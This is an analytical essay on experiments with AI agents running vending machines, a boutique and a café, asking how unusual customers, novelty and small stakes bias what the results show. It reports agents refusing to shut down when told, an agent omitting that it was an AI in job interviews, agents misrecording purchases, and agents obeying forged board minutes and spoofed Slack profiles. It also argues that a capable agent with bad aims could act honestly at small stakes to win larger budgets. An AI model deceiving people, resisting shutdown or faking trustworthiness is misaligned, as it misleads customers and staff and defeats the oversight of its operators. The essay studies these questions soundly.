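The closest comparison is between the office shop's first month and the newsroom machine's first week, because both ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Anthropic let the reporters test its setup from phase one. The office shop lost about $200 in a month, while the newsroom machine lost more than $1,000 in roughly a week, about twenty times as fast. The difference in customers may explain the gap, but Anthropic's staff had also been trying to trick the agent, so the comparison provides little evidence of how it would have done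 with ordinary shoppers.

The journalists also had less reason to hold back than Anthropic's employees, who had to live with their shop for months. The journalists' paper was going to write about the trial, and an agent that gives away a PlayStation makes a better story than one that runs its shop well.

The list of differences is longer for the second version. Anthropic's agent had no access to a payment interface and had to check with a human before buying anything, whereas the newsroom's could spend up to $80 by itself. Anthropic's agents also had months of customer records, several machines and a fellow agent that sold merchandise, and Anthropic admits that people often had to get them out of trouble. The newsroom cabinet relied on an honor system, so its income depended partly on whether people paid for what they took. A business that runs for three weeks also has little time to earn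 back the money lost on one disastrous purchase.

Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about the good results. If broadly similar agents could make money in one office and go broke in another, the profits at Anthropic did not come from the agent alone. Any forecast of how the agent would do elsewhere has to take into account who its customers will be.

Similarly, in the newsroom trial, the agent kept its rules with a handful of people and abandoned them with nearly 70. This is better evidence than a comparison between two companies, because the model, the cabinet and the employer stayed the same. But when Stern let in more people, the agent also received many more messages, and the conversations got longer. A crowd of good-faith customers might also have filled the context window, though they probably wouldn't have presented forged minutes.

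### The Fortune trial

The 2026 Vendo trial ended more calmly. According to Lichtenberg, the Fortune staff who could send it requests immediately tried to break it.

Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and telling Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too. It also refused another employee's request to terminate itself and hand control back to a human.

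That last refusal could be good or bad depending on who asked. An agent that shuts down whenever a customer tells it to is useless as a shopkeeper, but refusing its owner would be dangerous. Here the request came from a Fortune employee, not from Andon Labs. Petersson joked that a self-preservation instinct might be great news, but an agent can refuse a customer's orders without one.

Vendo did worse at ordinary work. Overloaded with requests, it recorded purchases it hadn't made and lost track of several orders. The night before the conference it rushed to order everything, and the goods arrived just in time. Andon Labs had seen this problem before. Backlund told Latent Space that customers at Anthropic got poor service when one agent had to jump between ten conversations, so the rebuilt shop ran several branches of the agent in parallel. Good-faith customers can overload an agent just as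 easily as jokers can, so overload seems more likely to matter in ordinary trade than being fooled by forged letters.

The newsroom agents fell for a forgery in 2025 and Vendo rejected one in 2026, but this is weak evidence of progress. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) states that Claude powers Andon Labs' technology, so Vendo may well have had a newer model from the same family. However, the newsroom agents also rejected their forgery at first and gave in only after further discussion, and Lichtenberg doesn't describe anyone pressing Vendo a second time. The tasks also differed, since Vendo was buying supplies for a conference and a successful trick would not have given the trickster's colleagues free snacks.

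Vendo's refusals of guns and drugs add little. Models already refused such things in the first office shop, which gave away tungsten cubes all the same. (The insects are a more interesting case, because they are legal and harmless, and an agent that simply wanted to please would presumably have ordered them.)

### Too many attacks, but weak ones

Office shops attract far more attacks than ordinary businesses do. Andon Labs reports that on most days each of its machines faced several attempts to trick it, although each served only about 70 people on average.

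The nearest thing to a count from ordinary trade concerns a chatbot for car dealers that went viral in December 2023 after people got it to agree to absurd requests. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and said that 99 percent failed, which would leave about 30 successes. The company also told The Autopian that tens of thousands of genuine shoppers used the chatbot every day. If so, jokers were a small minority of its users even on the weekend it went viral. Fullpath had an interest in saying this and decided for itself what counted as silly, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused such requests.

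At least one real shopper reportedly did behave this way, although Fullpath insisted that they don't. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts the case of a customer who spent an hour talking a small British company's chatbot into larger and larger discounts, up to 80 percent, and then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system didn't accept the discount code, and the owner canceled the order. The story comes from a single social media post, so it doesn't show how common such customers are. But the customer it describes wanted the product and was also willing to work on the chatbot for an hour to get it cheaply, and so doesn't fit clearly into either the good-faith or the adversarial group.

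Adversarial customers may be common. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* notes that people cooperate significantly less with an AI agent than with a human when they know which they are dealing with. Its own experiments found that this tendency to exploit machines differs between cultures. A customer who would be embarrassed to ask a human cashier for a third discount may not mind asking an agent. So the number of adversarial customers in a future market depends partly on whether people know they are talking to an AI.

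Petersson and Backlund disagreed about this on The Cognitive Revolution. Petersson thought the machines at AI companies were probably less realistic than Andon Labs' own simulation, in which nobody tries to trick the agent. Backlund replied that people will mess with any agent they can chat with. Petersson accepted that, but said the simulation would still be the better guide to a vending machine whose customers didn't know a language model was running it. Both could be right, because they were imagining different shops. Customers have very little opportunity to trick an agent that only sets prices and orders stock, and much more if they can chat with it.

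Jokers also differ from professional fraudsters, and this biases the results in the opposite direction. Someone who plays a trick for fun usually stops when it stops being funny, while a professional picks lucrative targets, learns from failures and reuses methods that work. There are exceptions. Long wrote 140 messages, which hardly any fraudster would do for a bag of crisps. But someone who expected to steal a million dollars could spend months on it or hire a team.

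A few skilled attackers can cause most of the losses. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attacks on 14 recent models. The attacks came from a prize competition to get money out of a simulated bank's payment agent. (Uchibeke's company develops the safeguard that the study tests.) When the agent was allowed to pay only certain recipients, models without the safeguard made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 replays. Two of the 790 sessions produced half of those transfers. Persistence also helps attackers. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of the tested behaviors after one attempt and on nearly all of them after ten.

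Suppose that such gifted attackers are equally rare among office customers, at 2 in 790. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 2/790)^n

The chance of meeting at least one attacker of the most damaging kind is 6 percent with the roughly 25 people at Fortune, 16 percent with 70 people, and nearly 100 percent with 10,000 customers. The assumption behind these figures is crude, because contestants choose to enter such a competition and journalists persuade people for a living. But it suggests that a small shop can face far too many attacks and still never meet the kind of attacker who would do the most damage to a large business. Luck could also explain part of the difference between the two trials, since Long alone was behind two of the newsroom's three free-for-alls.

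### Changing the mix

The transport formula from the first section corrects for an unusual mix of customers, and it works for profit as well as for rates. Let a be the share of requests that are tricks, s the share of tricks that succeed, L the loss from each success and m the margin on an honest sale. If every honest request leads to a sale, and a failed trick costs nothing, then

profit per 100 requests = 100 × [(1 − a) × m − a × s × L]

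The figures in the following table are invented, with a margin of $1 on each honest sale.

| Invented shop | Honest sales | Tricks | Tricks that succeed | Loss per success | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office full of jokers | 60 | 40 | 50% | $10 | −$140 |
| Street shop with a few jokers | 98 | 2 | 50% | $10 | +$88 |
| Street shop with professional fraudsters | 98 | 2 | 90% | $200 | −$262 |

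In the office, 60 honest sales bring in $60 and 20 successful tricks cost $200. In the first street shop, 98 honest sales bring in $98 and one successful trick costs $10. The agent is equally easy to trick in both. Someone who saw only the office accounts would expect the street shop to lose money, but it would make a decent profit.

The third shop faces as few tricks as the second, but 90 percent of them succeed. That averages 1.8 successful tricks per 100 requests, which at $200 each cost the shop $360. Reweighting the office results can't predict this loss, because no professional ever visited the office and its data therefore contain neither the 90 percent success rate nor the $200 loss per trick. An analyst who treated all adversarial customers as one type would forecast a profit of $88.

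The formula also gives the share of tricks at which a shop breaks even:

a = m / (m + s × L)

With the jokers' figures, the break-even share of trick requests is 1/(1 + 5), so the shop survives if fewer than one request in six is a trick. With the professionals' figures, the share is 1/(1 + 180), or one request in 181. A forecast for a future agent therefore depends much more on how capable the worst customers are than on how many people enjoy teasing it.

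Honest customers matter more than the table suggests, because its figures are based on the agent charging them full price. If the agent gave each of the 98 honest customers in the street shop ten cents off, that would cost $9.80, about as much as the one successful trick. In an ordinary shop, then, small discounts for everyone could cost as much as being easily fooled by forged documents. The discounts would also be better evidence about the agent's aims, since nobody would have deceived it into giving them.

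The most encouraging result comes from the second phase of the office shop, where Anthropic found that the agent had become much better at good-faith business and reliably set prices that left a margin. But neither Anthropic, Andon Labs nor the two publications published results for each type of customer, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula for any of these shops.

Even with full records, it would be hard to separate genuine customers from joking or hostile ones. The tungsten cubes began as a joke, but people then paid real money for them. Customers also treat different agents differently. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that xAI's employees may have tried more sophisticated tricks because Grok was harder to fool, while Anthropic's employees treated the more emotional Claude like a pet or mascot. If that is right, Grok faced harder tests, and comparing failure rates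 alone would make it look weaker than it was.

### Free testers

Andon Labs knows that its customers are unusual and regards this as an advantage. In its safety report, it says their behavior helps crowdsource safety testing. It concedes that this may "sacrifice some realism" but considers the tradeoff right for now. It says it may move to less adverse settings if models improve and become aware of their unusual situation. Graham took a similar view of the newsroom and called the journalists the most eloquent attackers he had seen.

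This argument is a good one when the goal is to find weaknesses. People who play for fun try things that nobody planned for, and they do it for free. A safety engineer is unlikely to write a test in which the agent has to decide whether it is a Soviet vending machine. A single success is enough to show that a weakness exists. It is useful to know that two agents can identify a forgery and then obey it anyway, even if such forgeries may be rare.

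Tricks that succeed against an AI-run shop in an office can reveal something about its weaknesses, but their success rate doesn't predict loss rates in a wholesale market. The share that succeed depends on who is trying, how long they keep at it and how much they enjoy it, and each of these is likely to be different in a wholesale market.

Incidents in an office are also less independent than they look. For example, the very cheap store credit and the $1 Cybertruck both came from the same "Happy Hour" promotion. Once someone finds a weakness, colleagues in the same chat channel can read about it and exploit it too, so ten losses may be evidence of only one weakness.

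Offices also have unusually helpful customers, who make the agent look safer than it is. Andon Labs' Happy Hour agent asked for guidance and cancelled orders only after a customer's question, and only an employee's warning stopped Anthropic's onion contract. Someone trading for profit with a company's purchasing agent has little reason to point out the agent's mistakes and may well benefit from them.

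Joking customers also test only some of a shop's weaknesses. They try to get free goods, odd products and funny announcements, because those amuse their colleagues. A thief might prefer to submit a supplier's invoice that is 2 percent too high every month, which jokers have little reason to try. If a shop withstands a month of jokes, its operators have learned little about whether it would notice the overcharging.

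Operators can still learn from the weaknesses that joking customers find. After the newsroom trial, for instance, they could require that any change to the agent's goals or authority come through a channel that customers can't write to. The rule would be sensible even if only one customer in a million ever forged the minutes of a board meeting, because it takes almost no effort to follow and that customer might take something more valuable than snacks.

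## How much of the result is novelty?

Anthropic's employees eventually began to tire of tricking their AI shopkeeper, and that alone could have raised its profits, even if the agent had learned nothing. Suppose a shop makes 50 ordinary sales a week at a margin of $1 each, half of all attempted tricks succeed, and each success costs the shop $10. The shop would lose $50 a week if employees tried 20 tricks, but would make an average of $25 if they tried only 5.

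Novelty can distort a shop's results. It brings in people who want to see an AI run a shop, and some of them buy things. Staff and suppliers may make allowances for an AI that they wouldn't make for a human manager. Everyone involved may also act differently because they know someone is watching.

The effect of the customers can be written as

weekly profit = m × (B + C) − s × L × J − F

Here B is the number of sales the shop would make anyway, C is the number of extra sales to curious people, J is the number of tricks, and F is fixed costs such as rent. As before, m is the margin on a sale, s is the share of tricks that succeed, and L is the loss from each. Over time C and J should both shrink, and the shop's profit will settle at the level B can support. The opening weeks overstate that long-run profit if m × C is larger than s × L × J, and understate it if m × C is smaller. In an office,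 where the customers are the same colleagues every week, C is probably small and J large. The reverse may well be true of a shop on the street.

### Andon Market

The boutique in San Francisco opened on 10 April 2026 with a lot of free advertising. The home page of Andon Market lists coverage by USA Today, NBC News and KRON4, as well as a front-page story in The New York Times. That story, reprinted as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), put the store's losses since opening at $13,000. (The newsletter article Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives the same figure as the amount spent, in which case the loss was smaller.)

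KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the agent told a local television station it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By May, the agent estimated monthly costs of roughly $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, the Observer reported. In mid-September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 budget remained and that revenue totaled about $20,000.

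That revenue averages $4,000 a month. If the agent's estimate in May was right for the first month, the other four brought in $3,000 to $3,500 each, or around half as much. Fading curiosity would produce this pattern, but so would an overly optimistic estimate. The store also got another wave of publicity in August because its agent had decided to fire an employee (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

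Even in April, the shop wasn't always busy despite the publicity. *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a post on iter.ca, describes few customers and two employees with nothing much to do. SFist expected most of the revenue to come from AI-obsessed tourists who would photograph the store and perhaps buy a $28 mug with its logo. None of the published accounts breaks down sales by type of customer, so we can't tell whether this happened.

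The shop lost $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks, a rate that would have emptied its account by the end of July. Over the next twenty weeks or so, it lost only about $27,000 more. Novelty may have little to do with the slower losses, since a new shop pays its painters and buys its first stock only once.

The $60,000 left in the account also makes the store look healthier than it is. The balance fell by $40,000 despite revenue of $20,000, so the account paid out about $60,000. Rent for five months is $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of the AI at around $20,000. That leaves $2,500 for everything else, which would pay one employee at $22 an hour for about two weeks of the store's advertised opening hours. Somebody must be paying some of the bills from another account. Those bills probably include the AI costs, because etailment describes them as money that Andon Labs owes to Anthropic.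 If they do, the store's loss was closer to $60,000 than to $40,000.

### Andon Café

The café in Stockholm had a livelier start, drawing 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to an AFP report that Nova News ran as *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* The version in The Express Tribune (2026) dates this to the first week. Backlund told the Observer that sales that week were 10,000 kronor (about $1,068). If the café was open every day, customers spent an average of 18 to 29 kronor ($2 to $3) each, so it appears that many came to look.

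The café's sales totaled 44,000 kronor after two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). One man paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. A startup would have much less reason to pay to name a pastry at an ordinary neighborhood café.

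By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of just over $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000, or about $28,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs may have added money between the two reports, which would explain the larger starting amount, but neither article mentions it. The screen's count began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, so it also includes setup costs. On the day of the reporter's visit, the café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch.

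The latest report, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026), found that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days the agent's token costs, the fees for the text its model processes, equaled or exceeded the day's revenue.

The April figure of 50 to 80 daily customers counts people, many of whom seem to have bought nothing, so comparing it with those 10 sales would overstate how much of the business was novelty. If a typical purchase was 50 kronor, the first week's revenue amounts to fewer than 30 purchases a day. The decline would still be steep, but less than the 80 percent or more that the headcounts suggest.

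The café also had less to sell by November. In the summer the agent noticed that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food altogether, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, some saying they would never return.

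The two explanations may be connected. When the sightseers stopped coming, more pastries would have gone stale. A competent manager would have ordered fewer, but the agent's solution would have driven away people who wanted lunch. In that case, fading novelty started the decline and bad management made it worse.

Andon Labs had switched the café from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June, so nobody can say how the original agent would have done once the curiosity wore off. Any new café also attracts some people who want to try it once, and there is no ordinary café to compare this one with.

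### Novelty as part of the business

The shops' operators have made the AI hard to ignore. The founders told The New York Times that they left off price tags so that customers would have to talk to the agent. According to the newsletter Sources, customers also have to call the agent to complete a purchase, although this isn't technically necessary. A shop employee said that the most consistent thing customers did was try to bargain with it.

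This arrangement affects who buys. Someone who came to see the AI will enjoy picking up a telephone to ask what a bar of soap costs, but a customer who only wants soap may prefer a shop with price tags. The phone therefore probably raises C and J while lowering B, the ordinary sales meant to keep the store going after the novelty is gone.

The agents have used the novelty too. Nextgov/FCW reported that when a reporter asked the café's agent what it wanted for the business, its answer included people coming for the novelty of a café run largely by an AI. The boutique's agent was more wary. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in the agent's name thirteen days after the opening, conceded that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI but argued that this could not sustain a three-year lease. It said that customers drawn by the novelty would return only if the shop was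 good.

A human manager would also make the most of free publicity, so doing this shows some business skill. But that skill will stop being useful if AI-run shops become common enough to matter economically, because people will no longer make a trip just to see one.

### Allowances from staff and suppliers

The café's baristas did a good deal to keep it running. PYMNTS reports that the agent missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and made up for it with expensive emergency orders, one of which brought a barista in at 5 a.m. on his day off. The agent also regularly asked a barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, to pay for purchases out of his own pocket. An employee who sees the job as an interesting experiment may tolerate such requests longer than one who just has a disorganized boss.

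These employees are probably not typical. Grzelczak at first thought the job advertisement was a joke, because it appeared on 1 April and its first line said that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied anyway, including some with PhDs. Grzelczak has also said he can add his own items to the menu, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, so the menu is not purely the agent's work.

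Allowances can also make an agent's results look worse. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, the boutique's store lead, Felix Johnson, said that the staff weren't pushing sales and just wanted to see what went right and wrong. He added that outside money would cover rent and operations for three years. With guaranteed pay and no pressure to make a profit, the staff had little reason to sell hard. Any shopkeeper, human or AI, whose staff don't try to sell would probably do badly.

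Much less is known about suppliers. The boutique's agent negotiated with a local artist over which of her works to display and the terms. Her husband, who works in AI, told Axios that the process felt like a preview of where the industry was heading. A couple with that attitude may be more patient than a wholesaler with many other customers, but we can't tell from one example how common such patience is.

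### Being watched

People often cite the "Hawthorne effect" to argue that being studied changes behavior. It is named after 1920s experiments at the Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting and measured workers' output. According to the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the room got darker, because the workers were responding to the attention.

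In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) analyzed the original data, which had been thought lost, and found that the pattern described in earlier accounts did not exist. The experimenters had changed the lights on Sundays, and output rose on the following Mondays, but it also rose on Mondays when the lights had not changed. Levitt and List did find weaker evidence of a Hawthorne effect. Output tended to be somewhat higher during experiments, and it responded more to changes in artificial light than to natural variation in daylight.

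The finding is a reason not to assume that observation has a large effect on the shops, and to be wary of simple before-and-after comparisons. A drop in café sales between April and November might have nothing to do with fading curiosity, just as Monday's output had nothing to do with the lighting. Weather, the missing food or the change of model could have caused the drop.

Still, the shops' staff and customers are observed more than Hawthorne's workers were. A large screen in the café shows its revenue and balance in real time. During the Axios reporter's visit to the boutique, the agent's touchscreen displayed a note that a reporter was in the store. A customer was alarmed to learn that the agent had been listening to the conversation.

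Levitt and List earlier theorized that scrutiny makes people care more about doing the right thing. But when the onlookers approve of tricking the agent, scrutiny may encourage more tricks. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, for example, performed for one another in a shared chat channel. A customer alone in the boutique has a smaller audience and might be more likely to just pay for the soap.

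### Which way the bias runs

Because novelty has several effects, its bias differs from one measure to another.

| Measure | Why novelty might raise it | Why novelty might lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | tourists buy souvenirs, and firms pay for publicity | some people dislike phoning an AI to ask a price |
| Profit | extra sales, and staff who cover for mistakes | tricks, haggling, and staff who don't push sales |
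| Attempts to trick the agent | people want to find out what it will fall for | no obvious reason |
| Share of attempts that succeed | people spend hours on them and share what works | many visitors try once and give up |
| Known mistakes | staff display them and reporters ask about them | staff fix some before anyone counts them |

Novelty affects which mistakes become known. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the café's baristas display the agent's strangest purchases to customers. Such a shelf records funny mistakes better than dull ones. It can hold fifteen kilograms of canned tomatoes, but it would not show that a supplier contract costs 4 percent too much. Readers of press reports may therefore get a fairly accurate list of the agent's absurd decisions but learn almost nothing about how good its ordinary ones were.

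Novelty probably lowered early profit at Anthropic's office shop and raised it at the café. The office shop did better as staff lost interest in tricking it, while the café did worse as visitors lost interest in seeing it. This is only a plausible reading, because both shops also changed in many other ways. Still, it makes the first month's profit or loss nearly useless as a forecast for either shop.

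Novelty distorts profit more than it distorts the share of requests that an agent grants. One customer told Axios that he tried, without success, to "gaslight" the boutique's agent over a $75 hoodie. He surely tried because of the novelty, but the agent's refusal is still some evidence of how it responds to such pressure, though a single refusal is weak evidence.

Employees at the boutique were late 27 times without a warning from the agent, according to etailment. Novelty may explain some of the lateness, since they might have been late less often under a human manager. It is harder to explain the agent's leniency by novelty. That looks more like the eagerness to please that earlier agents showed toward customers, although an employer might also overlook lateness to keep good staff.

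### Hiding the AI

Operators could remove the novelty by hiding from customers and staff that an AI is in charge. Sightseers would have no reason to come, pranksters would have no reason to target the shop, and baristas would be as patient with the agent's ordering mistakes as with any other manager's. The operators could then learn within weeks what ordinary trade looks like, instead of waiting for the novelty to wear off.

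The accounts disagree about how far the café already works this way. Business Today reports that most customers have no idea the manager is an AI. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews that visitors can't tell, because human baristas serve them. But the café has a screen describing the experiment and a telephone for talking to the agent. A customer could miss both on a first visit, but that would be harder after repeated visits.

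Hiding the AI from customers would also remove too much for some purposes. People tend to cooperate less with a machine than with a human, and they still know they are dealing with a machine after their curiosity wears off. If customers in the future setting being studied will know they are dealing with an AI, a shop that hides it will give too favorable a picture, even after all novelty has gone. Secrecy suits studies of agents that will work out of sight, setting prices and ordering stock.

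How dishonest it is to hide the AI's role depends on who isn't told. Few customers expect to learn who chose the coffee beans, and a shop that doesn't tell them has hardly wronged them. Employees have a much stronger claim to know who is hiring them, directing their work and possibly firing them. It would also be hard to keep the secret from them for long without outright lies, since the café's agent sends messages at all hours of the night.

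Those lies would damage the experiment as well. If the operator instructs an agent to pass as human, and it then lies to a barista who asks, the lie says little about the agent's own aims. An experimenter who wants to know whether agents deceive people in business would have contaminated the very behavior under study. (The boutique's agent has already left its nature unmentioned in some job interviews, without any reported instruction to do so.)

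It would be cheaper and more honest for staff to ask each customer at the till whether they came because of the AI. Axios found that some of the boutique's customers had, while others learned about it as they walked in. The operators could then report sales and haggling separately for the two groups. The groups would differ in other ways, since people who seek out an AI-run shop probably like technology more than passers-by do. But the passers-by would give at least a rough idea of B, the number that matters most for whether the business can last.

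### What novelty barely touches

Some of the agents' mistakes would have happened with any customers. The café's agent placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the agent forgets its past orders once they drop out of its context window. Customers' curiosity doesn't affect how much text a model can process, so this problem should recur in any business whose agent relies on the same kind of memory.

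The agent arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery for which the driver had no key or door code, and booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. The boutique's agent bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. All of these mistakes could have happened without pranksters or tourists among the customers.

Daily Sabah reports that the café's agent sometimes ordered far too much bread and on other days missed the bakeries' deadline. The missed deadlines are plainly the agent's fault, but the surplus bread may be partly due to novelty. Demand is hard to predict when it depends on how many people have recently read about the café in a newspaper, and an experienced human manager might also have thrown some bread away.

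The mistakes that novelty affects least are mostly failures of skill. The evidence about an AI's aims comes largely from conversations in which people ask for a discount, plead for an exception or try a made-up story. In these shops, many people do this because they are talking to an AI.

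## Does conduct with small sums predict conduct with large ones?

When an agent in one of these shops gave in to a customer, the shop usually lost a few dollars. An AI purchasing agent at a large company might someday face the same sort of plea over a contract worth millions. Whether it would also give in depends partly on what else changes with the sum, which may include what other people stand to lose, what the agent stands to gain, and how much the operator will tolerate before stepping in.

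### Small stakes of every kind

The operators paid for most of the mistakes. The boutique's largest commitment was its three-year lease, which totals $270,000, nearly three times the agent's budget. According to SFist, Petersson said Andon Labs helped with signing the lease and with permits. Andon Labs employs the boutique's staff on guaranteed pay, so a bad month for the shop doesn't reduce their wages.

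The agent's employees could still lose out on pay despite their protections. The magazine SUCCESS reports that the agent paid women $2 an hour less than a man it hired, a gap of about $4,000 a year in a full-time job. With so few employees, the gap could reflect experience or something else. Andon Labs doesn't expect the protections to last. The trade publication blooloop quotes its prediction that humans will not be able to stay in the loop and that such guarantees will become "intractable".

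An agent can't spend a bonus, so its "gain" has to mean whatever would help it bring about the outcomes its choices favor, such as money under its control, access to computer systems or influence over people. The shops offered little of this. In August 2025 Andon Labs wrote that its vending agents often tried to enter new markets and win customers, as any business would, but that none had refused to be shut down or tried to collect sensitive information. In one deployment, two agents worked for months under a third that acted as CEO, and neither tried to overrule it. This is mildly reassuring, but a vending agent has little use for its customers' sensitive information, and taking over from the CEO would have given an agent control of only a small snack business.

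The operators also limited how much damage the agents could do. Someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The scheme failed because a human had to complete every purchase. Another agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million, but a human reviewer stopped the email.

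The boutique's agent has had more freedom. In the post published in its name on Andon Market's site, it said it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. Software compares the agent's behavior with its instructions and alerts staff when it breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). But an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote in September that humans still had to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Both accounts could be right if only larger decisions need approval. In that case, the agent acted alone mainly on small orders, where Andon Labs could easily afford a mistake.

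### Who fired the employee?

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that the boutique's agent had decided to fire an employee. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that little was at stake, because guaranteed pay doesn't much help someone who has lost the job.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook the agent had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. But the agent had lost track of these rules, and Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reports that it excused each late arrival, including one on a Sunday when the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

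Andon Labs then asked the agent to search its memory for the handbook, which it found. Because it had no earlier formal step on file, the agent proposed a documented verbal warning and said it was ready to go further if Andon Labs saw a reason to. A staff member replied that there had already been several offline conversations about the lateness, and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit". The agent recommended dismissal only after this message. Petersson admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question" that signaled the answer he wanted, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026).

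*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that humans at Andon Labs reviewed the agent's recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), the agent advised that a person have the conversation with the employee.

So Andon Labs made the decision, with the agent's agreement. Its staff started the review, supplied the decisive facts, hinted at the conclusion and had the final say. The agent itself had proposed a warning. Stan also reports that the agent had issued progressive warnings for months, but this is hard to reconcile with the agent's statement that no formal step was on file.

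The agent may have had a good reason to change its mind, since it had just learned that earlier conversations hadn't worked. It may also have gone along with its boss, much as it had with the employee whenever the employee wrote to it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the agent the new facts without the hint. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the case on seven leading models and said most would have done the same, but if the replays included the hint, this result may only show that most models follow hints.

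The employee had a lot at stake and the agent had nothing obvious to gain. The case therefore offers some evidence about how an agent treats a person who can be hurt, but almost none about what it would do to get something for itself.

### How small stakes can hide an aim

Suppose that one agent never deceives anyone for gain, while another does so whenever it could gain more than $10,000. In a shop where no lie could bring in more than $100, both agents will have spotless records. Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit:

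odds after a clean record = odds before × P(clean record | second agent) / P(clean record | first agent)

Both agents would keep a clean record with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not change the odds of which agent is running the shop. This would still be true after ten years. A clean record is evidence only against agents that would have deceived someone for $100 or less.

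A capable agent with bad aims would have a further reason to behave well in a small shop. Operators tend to give larger budgets to agents that have handled small ones honestly, so an agent that wanted control of a large budget could improve its chances by being honest with a small one.

Misconduct at low stakes is much more informative than good conduct, because it shows that the agent didn't need a large reward to misbehave. According to Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, the boutique's agent chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Yet when one applicant remarked that the agent's camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. The agent was evidently willing to leave out an awkward fact to fill a shop job. Whether it would have lied outright for something more valuable is still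 unknown.

There is some reason to worry that an AI shopkeeper might behave worse when more is at stake. Tom's Guide's *AI was given a 9-5 job for a month as an experiment* notes that, shortly before the first office shop became public, Anthropic had reported that its own chatbot could resort to blackmail when threatened. Nobody threatened the shopkeeper with anything comparable in that first month.

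### Habits that don't depend on a reward

This argument applies to aims that an agent pursues only when the reward is large enough. Eagerness to please doesn't seem to depend on the size of the reward. An agent that grants a refund because someone asked nicely may well grant one a thousand times larger unless something stops it.

The nominal sums in the shops varied widely. One vending agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 as readily as others gave away snacks, and the imaginary million-dollar budget for algorithms didn't make the agent noticeably more careful. These cases suggest that a large number in a message is not enough to make such an agent cautious. The evidence is not very clean, though, because the agents were also bad at arithmetic and may not have understood what the numbers meant.

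The boutique's agent also stayed lenient after the dismissal. News Anyway describes a July incident in which an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the store 91 minutes late. The agent, by then running on the newer model Claude Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue". It may have lost track of the handbook again.

Models have been much less compliant in other situations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude found that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected its concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. The boutique's agent, by contrast, changed its recommendation after one leading question. The two situations differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in behavior to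 the higher stakes, but the simulation is evidence against the idea that a Claude model always defers to whoever is in charge.

Direct tests, which would keep the request the same and change only the sum, are scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes fairly close with a simulation in which AI assistants arrange group meals and trips. In each of its 25 scenarios, one user makes a specific request, and in nine the request concerns safety, such as having to eat early because of a medication schedule. When each user had a separate assistant, the group honored the request less often than a single assistant serving everyone did, and the higher stakes of the safety scenarios didn't remove the problem. But the safety scenarios differ from the others in more than their stakes, and they vary what a user could lose rather than what an agent could gain.

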